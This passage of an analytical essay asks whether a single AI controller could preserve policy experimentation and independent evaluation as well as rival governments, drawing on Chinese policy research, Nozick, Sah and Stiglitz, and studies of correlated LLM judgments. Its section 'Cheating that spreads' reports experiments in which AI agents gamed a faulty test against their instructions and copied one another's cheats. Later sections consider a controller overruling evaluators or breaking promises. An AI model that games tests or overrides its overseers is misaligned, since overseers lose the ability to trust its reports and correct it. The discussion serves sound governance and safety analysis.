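Luo and colleagues found the same reliance on local initiative in later years. Between 2004 and 2020, 82% of the policies that local governments had in force began locally, and about three-quarters of those spread from one local government to another without any action by the central government.

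This changed after Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012. According to Wang and Yang, the number of new central experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020, though it was still several times the yearly average of the 1980s and 1990s. After 2013, the share of local policies that came from the top rose by 40% in the working paper by Luo and colleagues (about 30% in their 2026 summary). Local governments also became about twice as likely to copy the details of central policies. Before 2013, officials who introduced new policies were more likely to be promoted. Afterward that advantage disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly did better.

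Some scholars don't see this as a decline. Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, think model projects and their spread now work alongside centrally led "nationwide coordinated work". *Institutionalized trial and error* describes a move toward experiments with formal rules. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) mentions scholars who believe the government's resilience depends on local experiments, so discouraging them threatens its survival.

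Luo and colleagues tried to measure the cost of centralizing policies that promote particular industries. Policies from the central government were 18% to 22% less well matched to local industry and private investment. Some provinces with little wind, for example, built wind farms that could not pay for themselves. Centralization also helped policies spread, because officials competing for the same promotions had been reluctant to copy a rival, who would get the credit, but were more willing to adopt a policy from Beijing. By a rough calculation, the costs were still more than four times the benefits, with about 400 billion yuan in lost output. The measure favors industries that a region already has, so it may undervalue policies meant to build new ones or protect national security.

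An AI controller might avoid this trade-off. Its administrators would not be jealous of one another, so they could copy freely without orders, and the controller could let each of them adapt policies to local conditions. It would also know more about those conditions than Beijing does. But better information was not enough in China. Luo and colleagues point out that the center's knowledge of local conditions had improved a great deal in recent years, yet central policies still fitted those conditions worse than local policies did. Officials had learned that they would be rewarded for complying. An AI administrator built to be obedient might also build wind farms where there was no wind, unless the controller had instructed it to object to unsuitable policies.

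## Would one controller permit enough real local variation?

A controller could order its administrators to object to unsuitable policies, but it would learn little from objections alone. Someone has to try alternative policies, even when the controller considers them mistakes.

Better technology might give a controller the local knowledge that separate governments now have. Their variety may be harder to replace, and a society that never tries anything new will get stuck with the first decent arrangement it finds.

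### Random changes and directed searches

Evolution produces variety through mostly random mutations. A controller could easily imitate this by changing a few rules at random in each region. But reformers and entrepreneurs may spend years on one idea, working out which changes fit together, and they can end up much further from current practice than a series of random changes would take them.

Suppose a legal code has 20 yes-or-no features, and it would work much better if a government changed a certain four of them together. Changing only some of the four makes things worse, so nobody can find the improvement one step at a time. There are 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20. If 400 regions each tried a different set at random, the chance that one of them found the right set would be about 8%. Now suppose a reformer works out that only eight of the features affect one another. There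 are 70 ways to choose four features out of eight, so 70 regions would be enough to find the improvement.

But if any of the four features is missing from the reformer's eight, all 70 trials will fail, and so will any later search that starts from the same assumption. The main danger for a controller is that its searches could be numerous and intelligent but all share one mistaken assumption. To guard against this, it could try random changes in the other 330 regions, which would have about a 7% chance of finding the improvement in each round. If it never repeated a failed combination, it would find the right one within 15 rounds, which could take 75 years with five-year trials.

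DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, shows that one designer can create variety deliberately. A program that practices only against itself may settle on a strategy that works against its own play but loses to anything unusual. DeepMind therefore had hundreds of versions of the program compete in a virtual league, and trained some of them to find weaknesses in the others. They used different strategies, but all were part of one training process with one overall aim. A controller could similarly reward some regions for exposing the faults in its favorite policies. Its task would be harder than DeepMind's, though, because a school reform may not produce a result as clear as a win in StarCraft.

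A controller would also waste less effort. If 70 governments each picked one of the reformer's 70 options at random, they would cover only about 44 of them, because some would pick the same option. A controller could assign a different option to each region and keep a record of every failure. But if it wrongly recorded an option as a failure, or if conditions changed so that a failed option would now work, no region would try that option again. The controller would therefore need to retest some of the options it had rejected.

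Large companies seem to be a discouraging precedent. They have plenty of money and information, but they rarely create new businesses as well as the outside economy does, partly because a new business may take customers from the company's main product and its founders want a larger share of the profits than the company wants to give them. An AI controller whose parts all served the same objective would have neither problem, but it would still have to be patient. Many good businesses look like bad ideas for years, so a company has to leave its ventures alone for a long time without supporting every bad one forever. Startup incubators often manage this reasonably well.

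A capable controller could probably match the variety that rival governments produce, if it chose to. People have often designed machines that outperform their natural equivalents, and a controller could design its search instead of leaving it to chance. In theory, an ideal way to explore would be to list every way the world might be, give each a probability, and choose the series of trials with the best expected long-run results. No computer could do this exactly for a whole society, and a controller whose list left out the truth would have no reason to look for it.

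### Twenty governments or twenty copies

Suppose that most experts underrate a good policy. Their estimates of it follow a bell curve, and the average estimate is one standard deviation below the level at which the policy would seem worth trying. Each judge then has about a 16% chance of thinking it worth a trial. If 20 governments judge independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is

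1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%.

If a controller asks 20 identical copies of one judge, they all give the same answer, and the chance stays at 16%.

Supporters of the controller have two good replies. One is that the controller could test policies it had rejected. It could set aside 20 of its 400 regions for these and choose which ones to test by lottery. If it had rejected 200 proposals, a good one would have a 10% chance of selection in each round and would be tested within ten rounds. This works less well if the controller has rejected 20,000 proposals, and not at all if nobody thought of the good one.

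The other reply is that real governments are not independent either. Their officials attend the same universities, read the same research and follow the same fashions. If shared influences account for half of the variation in the 20 governments' estimates, the chance that at least one tries the policy falls from 97% to about 65%, the same as with six fully independent governments. If shared influences account for nine-tenths of the variation, the chance is only about a third. A controller could improve on these chances by using judges who differ from one another more than the governments do.

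Independent governments would also try more kinds of bad policies. Imagine 100 harmful policies, each with a 16% chance of appealing to any given judge. With 20 independent governments, about 97 of the policies would be tried, each in about three places. If 20 regions followed copies of one judge, only about 16 would be tried, but all 20 regions would adopt each of them. The total number of bad trials would be the same. Spreading the failures thinly is better for something like a bad school curriculum, because nearby regions without it provide a comparison. But if theitem being tried is an engineered organism that could spread around the world, even a single trial might be too dangerous.

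### How alike are AI judges?

A controller might use many AI systems as judges, so it matters how differently they think. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones would score 1. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

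In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the earlier study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do seem to repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

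Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The models produced 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, but most of the rare ones came from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. Changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. A controller that asked each judge for its single best idea might therefore get mostly the same idea, but it could ask for 20 ideas and test the unusual ones. Neither study collected answers from people, so we can't tell from them whether 20 AI judges are more alike than 20 human ones.

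Models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is encouraging for exploration, because a controller that tried every model's answer would nearly always try the right one, even though a majority vote would often miss it.

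*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. If this pattern continues, better AI judges will be less independent. Some of the similarity may arise because the questions that good models still get wrong would mislead almost anyone.

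None of these studies asked models to propose policies for a society. A controller could run that test itself, using a score from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026):

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same).

Here D_random is the average distance between random pairs of answers, D_different is the distance between different models' answers to the same request, and D_same is the distance between one model's repeated answers. If these were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, N would be about 0.86. If N were 1, asking a second model would add no more variety than asking the first one again.

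If its AI judges were too similar, a controller could train them on different data and stop them from communicating. But it would still be choosing the data. It might get more surprising ideas by letting people govern themselves, because they already differ in ways nobody designed.

### Filtering communities through exit

Bostrom's idea that a good singleton might keep an internal ecology of different societies resembles the "framework for utopia" that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In Nozick's framework, any group may found a community with its own rules, and people may join any community that will have them and leave any they dislike. One community might ban private property while another has hardly any rules. A central authority stops communities from conquering one another, but nobody may force their own idea of a good life on everyone else.

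Bader's *The framework for utopia* distinguishes several of Nozick's arguments. The most relevant here concerns how people could find out what a good society is like. Nozick contrasted design devices with filter devices. Someone using a design device works out what the best society would be and then builds it. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. Filtering requires less knowledge. For example, parents who could not design a good school can often recognize a bad one after their child has spent a year there. Nozick thought human life was too complicated for anyone to design the best society in advance, and that people would have to try out ideas in practice rather than only simulate them on a computer.

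In Nozick's framework, residents filter communities by staying or leaving. Communities that people abandon shrink or disappear, and founders of new ones can copy those that last. As the surviving communities improve, new ones have to be better to attract residents. A controller that tests 50 policies and keeps the best ten also filters, but it decides what to eliminate. When residents decide, they can sustain a community that the controller would have closed or abandon one that it would have kept.

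This works only if people who stay do so because they like the place. Suppose a resident rates life in their community at 6, life in another at 10, and the burden of moving at 5. They will stay because the burden exceeds the gain of 4, and a controller that only counted departures would treat them as satisfied. Bader gives other reasons people may stay somewhere they don't want to be. A group of friends may all prefer another town but fail to organize a move together. People may wrongly believe that a better community is about to collapse, or lack the willpower to leave.

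A controller could help with most of these. It could pay moving costs, publish honest comparisons and help groups move together, which rival countries with closed borders seldom do for one another's citizens. It could also subsidize new communities. Bader points out that Nozick's framework permits experiments without requiring any, so people might be too cautious to try enough. A government with more powers than Nozick wanted might do better.

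But Bader also finds gaps in the argument for the framework. Under that argument, a community is ideal for its members if none of them would rather belong to another one that they think would last. A ruler could meet that standard by killing or brainwashing everyone who was dissatisfied. Nozick's theory of individual rights forbids both, but the argument from exit does not. A controller that aimed to minimize the number of people who want to leave could do the same, so it would need separate rules protecting people's lives and minds.

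### An archipelago under one authority

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) described what such rules might look like. In this thought experiment, a wizard reveals a large group of uninhabited islands, and people with similar values found communities there. Conservative Christians can ban whatever they consider immoral, and libertarians can abolish business regulations. People trying to lose weight can live where nobody leaves open boxes of donuts in the office.

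One central authority, called UniGov, governs relations between the islands. It has the only army, which it uses to prevent invasions and to stop pollution that harms other islands. It also forbids any island to broadcast to people who don't want to listen. Anyone can ask a UniGov embassy for a free ticket to another community. If an island tries to keep people in by force or by threatening their families, UniGov destroys it.

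UniGov could easily be an AI controller. The arrangement would give it many different societies to learn from, and it would have less reason than a national government to impose its own idea of a good life. But if the rule about broadcasts lets each island decide how much outside information to admit, an island with a failing economy can keep its residents from learning about a more successful neighbor. Alexander partly solves this by requiring every child to take a UniGov class about the other communities. Adults might still need access to the same information.

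Alexander doubts that exit would discipline communities well. Americans can move between 50 states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons. The people most able to leave a country are very poor refugees with nothing to lose and very rich people whose money is already elsewhere. This is a serious problem if exit is the main filter, but it matters less for producing variety. An island can try an unusual law even if nobody moves there, and people on other islands can see what happens.

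### Could the controller promise not to interfere?

If the controller can close a community, that community is free only within limits the controller already accepts. The controller may allow thousands of religions, cuisines and school systems because it considers them all harmless. It is most likely to close the communities it thinks are making a terrible mistake. It will sometimes be right, but when it is wrong, these are the communities it could learn the most from.

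Suppose the controller promises a community 20 years to try a new economic system. After five years, it is 95% sure that the system is bad. If it is right, each of the remaining 15 years will cost 1 unit of welfare. If it is wrong, each year will bring a gain of 1, and spreading the system elsewhere will add 200. By its own estimate, continuing is worth

0.05 × 215 − 0.95 × 15 = −3.5,

so it has a reason to break its promise. But suppose that in cases like this, the controller is right only 80% of the time. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 215 − 0.8 × 15 = +31, and closing the community would be a costly error.

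A careful controller could discover that it was overconfident by checking how often it had been right when it was 95% sure, and then adjust its estimates. This is a strong reply, because the controller would then keep the promise without anyone forcing it to. However, it could check its record only if it had let some communities continue after judging that they were failing. If it had always closed them, it would never find out whether any would have succeeded.

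The possibility of closure also affects what people attempt. A community with a 10% chance of closure each year has only about a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. Few people would build houses, train for new professions or raise children under rules that will probably disappear. Founders would also learn to propose only what the controller likes. A controller that wanted real variety would therefore have a selfish reason to keep its word, but that might not be enough when the controller believed people were suffering.

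Hong Kong shows how such a promise can weaken. China's government promised that the city would keep its own system for 50 years after Britain returned it in 1997. In 2020, after large protests, Beijing imposed a national security law without the approval of Hong Kong's legislature. Beijing says it has kept the promise, but nobody in Hong Kong has the power to overrule its interpretation.

A law would not bind the controller if it also controlled the courts. Engineers could try to build it so that it could not close a community before its term ended, but that safeguard would last only as long as the controller left it in place. The communities would be best protected if they had their own food, energy, weapons and AI systems, so that they could resist, but an AI they could successfully resist would no longer control them.

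The remaining option is to make the controller value respect for communities. That may be easier than giving it a complete and correct idea of a good society. A controller with mistaken views about schools or religion might still leave people alone if it valued keeping promises for its own sake. But a promise not to formally close communities would not be enough, because the controller could keep it while cutting off a community's supplies, refusing permission for new communities like it, or using its powers of persuasion to get the residents to vote to disband.

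### Children, captives and outsiders

An absolute promise not to interfere would also be a bad idea. The argument for leaving communities alone holds only if members can leave and any harm stays inside the community. It doesn't cover a community that imprisons its workers or poisons a river it shares with others.

Some people may be held captive by an earlier agreement. Suppose someone signs a contract to stay in a commune for life and changes their mind ten years later. Bader shows that Nozick's two lines of argument conflict here. Nozick's theory of rights lets the commune enforce the contract, while his argument for utopia requires that the person be free to leave. The second answer is clearly better for learning, because when a community holds people to old promises, their staying is no longer evidence that they want to live there. The controller could let people leave and settle their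 debts afterward. Similarly, UniGov might charge higher taxes to people who raised their children on an island with expensive public schools and then moved away to avoid paying for other children's schooling.

Limits on communities to protect outsiders can easily grow too broad. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers little more than violence and theft, from a loose one that includes indirect damage to the moral fabric of society. Under the loose principle, people can describe almost anything they dislike as harmful, from religious schools to gay marriage, so a controller could use it to close any community while claiming to respect self-rule. The strict principle would miss some real harms, such as carbon emissions. A reasonable compromise would be for the controller to publish a short list of physical harms before any community begins, and to stop the harmful practice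 rather than close the whole community. The list should not include losing residents to a more successful neighbor, because the controller could then prevent the comparisons that show which communities are failing.

Children are the hardest case, since they did not choose their community and may not know they can leave. UniGov enforces strict laws on how parents raise them. But every experiment with schools is an experiment on children, and if the controller banned any school it expected to harm them, it would test only schools it already approved of. It could instead set a lower minimum standard, such as safety from violence, the ability to read, and knowledge of how to leave. Some children would still get a worse education than the controller could have given them, even if everyone else learned something from the experiment.

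## Who would judge the results?

A controller that let communities run their own schools would still have to decide which schools had failed. A trial may show that exam scores fell by 3 points, but someone has to decide whether the fall is real, whether it matters and whether the school should close. The trial is useful only if that judge can say the policy failed.

### Officials who can't afford to fail

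In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Campbell (1969) distinguished between trapped and experimental administrators. Trapped administrators have promised that a reform will work, so they could lose their jobs if an honest evaluation shows that it failed. Experimental administrators have promised only to keep working on a problem. They can tell voters that they will try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if nothing improves, so they can admit that A failed.

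Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor announced that the policy had saved 40 lives. But deaths had fallen by almost as much in two earlier years without a crackdown. The governor had also acted just after a record year, and the year after a record is usually lower. Campbell thought the crackdown did some good, but the evidence was much weaker than the governor's announcement suggested.

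A controller would not face elections, so it could be an experimental administrator more easily than a governor could. But it might still become trapped if people obeyed it partly because they believed it rarely made mistakes, since it would then have a reason to hide its failures. It could also misjudge a policy without wanting to deceive anyone. If it used the same mistaken theory of human behavior to design a policy, choose what to measure and interpret the data, each step would seem to confirm the others.

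### When a second judge helps

A second judge can help even if it is no better than the first. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied an organization that must accept or reject projects, some good and some bad. Each judge looks at a project and reports only yes or no. Suppose a judge accepts good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3.

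If two independent judges each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, an organization that requires both to agree accepts 0.8² = 64% of the good projects and 0.3² = 9% of the bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. In what they call a polyarchy, either judge can approve a project alone, so the organization accepts 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the good projects and 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the bad ones. Rival governments resemble a polyarchy because any of them can try a policy that the others have rejected.

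The better rule depends on how much a good project gains compared with what a bad one loses. Suppose half of the projects are good and each bad one loses 1. If a good project gains 1, the hierarchy earns an average of 0.275 for each project it considers, compared with 0.25 for a single judge and 0.225 for the polyarchy. If a good project gains 2, the polyarchy earns 0.705 and the hierarchy 0.595. A society should therefore let either judge approve a trial that could do little harm and might bring a great improvement, but require both to approve something that could do serious harm.

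If the second judge is a copy that makes the same mistakes, the two never disagree. Both rules then accept 80% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones, just as a single judge would.

An organization with more independent judges can reduce both kinds of error at once. Suppose two pairs of judges examine every project, and a project goes ahead if both members of at least one pair approve it. The organization then accepts about 87% of the good projects and 17% of the bad ones. If a group of four judges, arranged the same way, replaces each of the original four, the figures are about 94% and 6%. Sah and Stiglitz show that adding more layers could eliminate errors, and that only the cost prevents it. A controller could run a million AI judges cheaply, but if they were all copies, they would accept the same 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones as a single judge.

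### One ruler or many

Independence also matters when societies choose who will rule. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compared political authority to an investment. Suppose a society divides its wealth equally among managers who work independently, and each is equally likely to gain 5% in a year or lose 3%. The average return is 1% for any number of managers. The standard deviation is 4 percentage points with one manager but 1 point with 16, because their gains and losses partly cancel out.

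By the same reasoning, Sah concluded that centralizing authority makes performance more volatile without changing its average. A highly centralized country may do very well, as Singapore did under Lee Kuan Yew, or very badly, as Uganda did under Idi Amin.

The averages are equal because Sah assumed that the few rulers of a centralized society and the many rulers of a decentralized one come from the same pool, so they have equal ability on average. Sah also assumed that rulers act independently and that a society gains nothing from having one ruler coordinate everything. Sah did not claim that real centralized and decentralized societies perform equally well on average. Volatility can also lower the average over time, because one bad ruler may damage a country so much that even good successors can't restore it for many years.

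Supporters of centralization can answer that a society with few rulers will choose them more carefully. Imperial China, for example, used demanding examinations to select a few powerful officials. Sah replied that candidates learn how to pass such tests without becoming better rulers, and that nobody can foresee which abilities a society will need. The developers of a controller would have the same two problems if they relied on test scores to decide whether it was fit to govern.

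### What if the controller is a much better judge?

Supporters of the controller would reject the assumption of equal ability. If the controller accepted 99.5% of good policies and 1% of bad ones, it would do better alone than a majority vote of 16 independent ordinary judges, which would accept about 99% of the good policies and 3% of the bad ones. Giving one ordinary judge a veto over the controller's decisions would make matters worse, because the society would adopt only 0.995 × 0.8 ≈ 80% of the good policies. It would also adopt fewer bad ones, 0.3% instead of 1%, but that would not make up for the loss if the stakes were equal.

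This is a strong argument for letting a very capable controller make most decisions, but its mistakes would be harder to discover. If it wrongly accepted a harmful policy, it could repeat the error everywhere, and it might give the same answer if asked to review the policy. Sixteen governments would make more mistakes in total, but they would not all make the same ones.

Greater ability also doesn't remove the danger of ruin. Suppose a new controller has a 95% chance of governing better than any government in history and a 5% chance of doing lasting damage to the whole society. Its average performance might be excellent, but if it turned out to be harmful, people could not replace it. People would need good evidence of its ability before giving it power, and that evidence would have to come from judges other than the controller.

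### How independent are AI judges?

A controller might look for independent judges among AI models from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

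The value of such a panel is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong about 9% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the pairs on which they all agreed.

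Kohli estimated that panels of people are about twice as independent as AI panels. But the comparison favors people, because their own majority decided which answers were correct, so most of them could never be counted as wrong on the same question.

More capable models can be even less independent of each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

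Even so, a majority vote among those three models was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of 11 models, including five much weaker ones, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right only 91.5% of the time. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the strong models had less of an advantage, and the mixed panel was right more often (71.3% compared with 68.0%). High accuracy can therefore make up for a lack of independence, but only on subjects where the judges are in fact more accurate. Hossain and colleagues could identify those subjects because they had trusted answers to compare with the models' choices, but nobody has such answers for most policies.

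An AI judge may also underrate those who know more than it does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes the effects of using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrates weaker models because it marks their mistakes as correct whenever it has made the same ones. When the judge gets a question wrong, it also marks right answers as wrong, so it underrates stronger models. A controller that evaluated communities this way would underrate the ones that had understood something it had not.

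Models may also favor their own work, although the evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it, out of a possible 7. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models prefer a familiar style or kind of evidence. If so, a controller could favor its own policies simply because it used the same idea of a good policy to design and judge them.

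Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a reason to be cautious about such findings. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less by chance. When the researchers compared how often models chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models', about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

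Hiding who made a choice may matter more when there is no right answer. On such a task, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges did not favour their own choices when they did not know who had made each one. But judges gave higher scores to choices labelled "self", even when the label was false. A controller should therefore hide from the judges which policies are its own, and also use judges that did not help design those policies.

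### Cheating that spreads

Even an accurate judge may not keep a controller's administrators honest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents wrote computer programs. One test for each program was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating in a way its instructions prohibited. Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

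In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the team's records, even though the records nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected it. Vaid also planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A controller's administrators might similarly teach one another how to make a trial look successful. One wrongly approved trial could do a lot of damage if hundreds of administrators copied it, so the judge's error rate alone would understate the danger.

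The experiments also suggest some remedies. When honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A controller could therefore choose its administrators carefully, circulate warnings and keep the details of cheats out of shared records. Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is hard to know how often the problem would arise in government.

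### Judges outside the controller

The controller could instead seek judges outside its own system. They would differ in what they could see and in who could remove them.

| Judge | What it can see | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who can leave | Their own lives, including things nobody measures | Whoever can close the borders or the alternatives |
| Courts | The cases people bring, and whether officials followed the rules | Whoever appoints judges and enforces rulings |
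| Human auditors | The records they can obtain and understand | Whoever pays them and controls the records |
| Separately built AI systems | Almost anything the controller can see, if they get the raw data | Whoever controls their computers and electricity |
| Prediction markets | Knowledge scattered among people willing to bet | Whoever runs the market and decides which bets have won |

In a society with a controller, the controller would nearly always judge the results, unless someone had deliberately arranged otherwise.

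Residents notice problems that no one thought to measure, but asking for their opinions may not reveal much. Campbell explained, with some irony, how a trapped administrator could collect grateful testimonials. People praise a program more when they give their names, speak directly to the person in charge and expect that person to keep influencing their lives. A controller that knew who everyone was and ran all their public services would meet all these conditions. Moving away is harder than giving praise, so a departure is better evidence, although it doesn't show which policy made someone leave.

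Courts could protect a trial from some kinds of manipulation. If the controller had promised to end a policy when deaths rose by 5%, a court could hold it to that promise. A court would be less useful if the controller had chosen the wrong outcome to measure, because the controller would still have followed its own rules.

Human auditors can do useful work even inside the government they examine. Campbell noted that American unemployment and cost-of-living figures have embarrassed the administrations that published them. Congress requires Medicare to get its actuary's approval before expanding a payment model nationally, and the agency can't overrule Congress. The economists who showed that China's government misread its own trials did not depend on that government for their jobs. Auditing a controller would be harder, because the auditors might not understand its reasoning and would probably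 need AI systems to help them read its records.

Separately built AI systems could keep up with the controller, but they might share its mistakes. They would be most useful if they had different training data and people could test them on questions with known answers. They would also need to collect some of their own data, because even an independent judge is of little use if the controller chooses all its evidence.

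In a prediction market, people bet on future events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment in a region is lower five years after a reform begins. If it sells for 30 cents, traders think the chance is roughly 30%. Local people who knew that employers were planning to leave could profit from their knowledge without persuading an official. But if the controller also calculated the unemployment rate, traders would be betting on the number it would announce.

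Using several kinds of judge would help, since each could notice what the others missed. AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of Campbell's later work, describes a proposal for "competitive cross-validation", in which separate groups of evaluators criticize one another's results. Local communities would also test one another's ideas before adopting them. A controller that set up such a network could also shut it down.

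### Can the controller have judges it can't overrule?

Evaluators are not fully independent if the controller can overrule them, however different their opinions are. But evaluators it can't overrule share its power, so it is no longer a controller as defined here.

The controller could try to avoid this problem by voluntarily leaving its evaluators alone. Sah and Stiglitz considered a similar objection to their own model, that a hierarchy can do anything a polyarchy can because it can always decentralize itself. They replied that people with the right to intervene also have a duty to do so when something seems wrong, and must keep collecting information to find out when that is. A hierarchy is therefore equivalent to a polyarchy only if it makes "hard and fast commitments not to intervene."

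With the earlier numbers, the controller alone accepts 80% of good policies and 30% of bad ones. If an equally good, independent evaluator must also approve each policy, those figures fall to 64% and 9%. If the controller overrules half of the evaluator's vetoes at random, they rise to 72% and about 20%. If it overrules every veto, the evaluator has no effect and the figures return to 80% and 30%.

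A capable controller might usually be right about which vetoes to overrule. But, as with closing communities, it would have to test its confidence by sometimes letting a veto stand when it would rather overrule it. For example, it could let the veto stand in some regions and compare them with regions where it overruled it.

If evaluators had final authority to end any trial by declaring it a failure, they could impose their own preferences on the society without ever proposing a policy. They could also delay an urgent response to an epidemic. Someone would then need to judge the evaluators, and the same question would arise about that judge.

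A compromise would let evaluators publish findings that the controller could not suppress, but would not let them block anything. This would preserve much of the information that independent judges provide while taking little power from the controller. It would work well if the controller acted on reports of its mistakes. In a democracy, though, a critical report also matters because voters, legislators or courts can act on it. If only the controller could act, evaluators would have no remedy when it ignored them. They would also need some protection from the controller to keep publishing, and that protection would limit the controller's power.

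Supporters can also reply that a single authority may divide its powers. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a democratic world republic, which could have a legislature, courts and an audit office that could not dismiss one another. Similarly, one AI system could propose policies, another could run the trials and a third could judge them, each with its own computers and none able to alter the others. Together they could still prevent wars and make binding decisions for the whole society.

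Having a separate system judge the results is a good reply to the case for rival governments. It weakens that case because a society might then have independent judges without splitting into separate countries. But anyone who makes this reply concedes that the policymaker should not have the final word on whether its own policies worked. They also give up the original proposal, because no single AI is in control if the judging system can stop the policymaking system. The result is closer to constitutional government with AI officials.

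The divided powers would also need to be independent in practice. If society built the three branches from leading models like those in Hossain and colleagues' study, together they might be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows how a committee can correct its members' errors, but it assumes that all the members want the same thing and differ only in judgment. If all three branches thought that schools existed only to raise exam scores, they could check one another's statistics perfectly and still approve the wrong schools.

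## Could experiments reveal that the controller's own aims are wrong?

Trials can show which policy does best on the chosen outcome, but not whether that outcome was the right one to choose. Judges who share an aim have the same limit.

### A better score and a worse result

Suppose a controller judges schools only by their exam scores. Policy A, long hours of drilling, raises scores by 10 points but leaves children anxious and lonely, a harm worth 6 points that nobody measures. Policy B raises scores by 7 points and does no harm. Policy B is better, with a net benefit of 7 points against 4 for Policy A, but the controller chooses A because it compares only the exam scores.

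More trials would only make the controller more confident in A. If scores vary between regions with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the controller tries each policy in 20 regions, A will score higher about 97% of the time. The other 3% of the time, the controller will choose the better policy by luck. With 200 regions for each policy, A will almost always score higher.

Searching through more policies can also harm children. Suppose each policy's score is the sum of a gain from real learning and a gain from drilling, which teaches nothing, and that the two gains vary independently and by the same amount from policy to policy. On average, half of a high score then comes from drilling. If drilling does twice as much harm as it adds to the score, policies that score 10 have an average net effect of 5 − 10 = −5, and those that score 20 average −10. Children therefore become worse off as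 the controller finds higher-scoring policies.

A competent controller would probably measure anxiety too. It could also track sleep, friendships and a thousand other outcomes, and look for any that got worse. It might discover that exam scores poorly predicted something it cared about more. If it wanted children to have good working lives and used scores as an early sign, a 30-year study might show that children taught under policy B did better at work. The controller would then stop using exam scores as readily as it would drop a failed policy.

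Trials can therefore correct a wrong measure if the measure was standing in for a deeper aim. They can't correct the controller's deepest aim, because facts about what a policy does don't determine how much each effect matters. If the controller gives loneliness no weight, an increase in loneliness won't count against a policy, even if the trial measures it perfectly.

### Testing a way of life by living it

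The English philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested another kind of test in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that there should be "different experiments of living", in which people may try any way of life that doesn't injure others and find out in practice what it is worth. Someone who gives up a career to join a monastery is finding out whether a life of prayer is worth having, rather than comparing two means to an agreed end.

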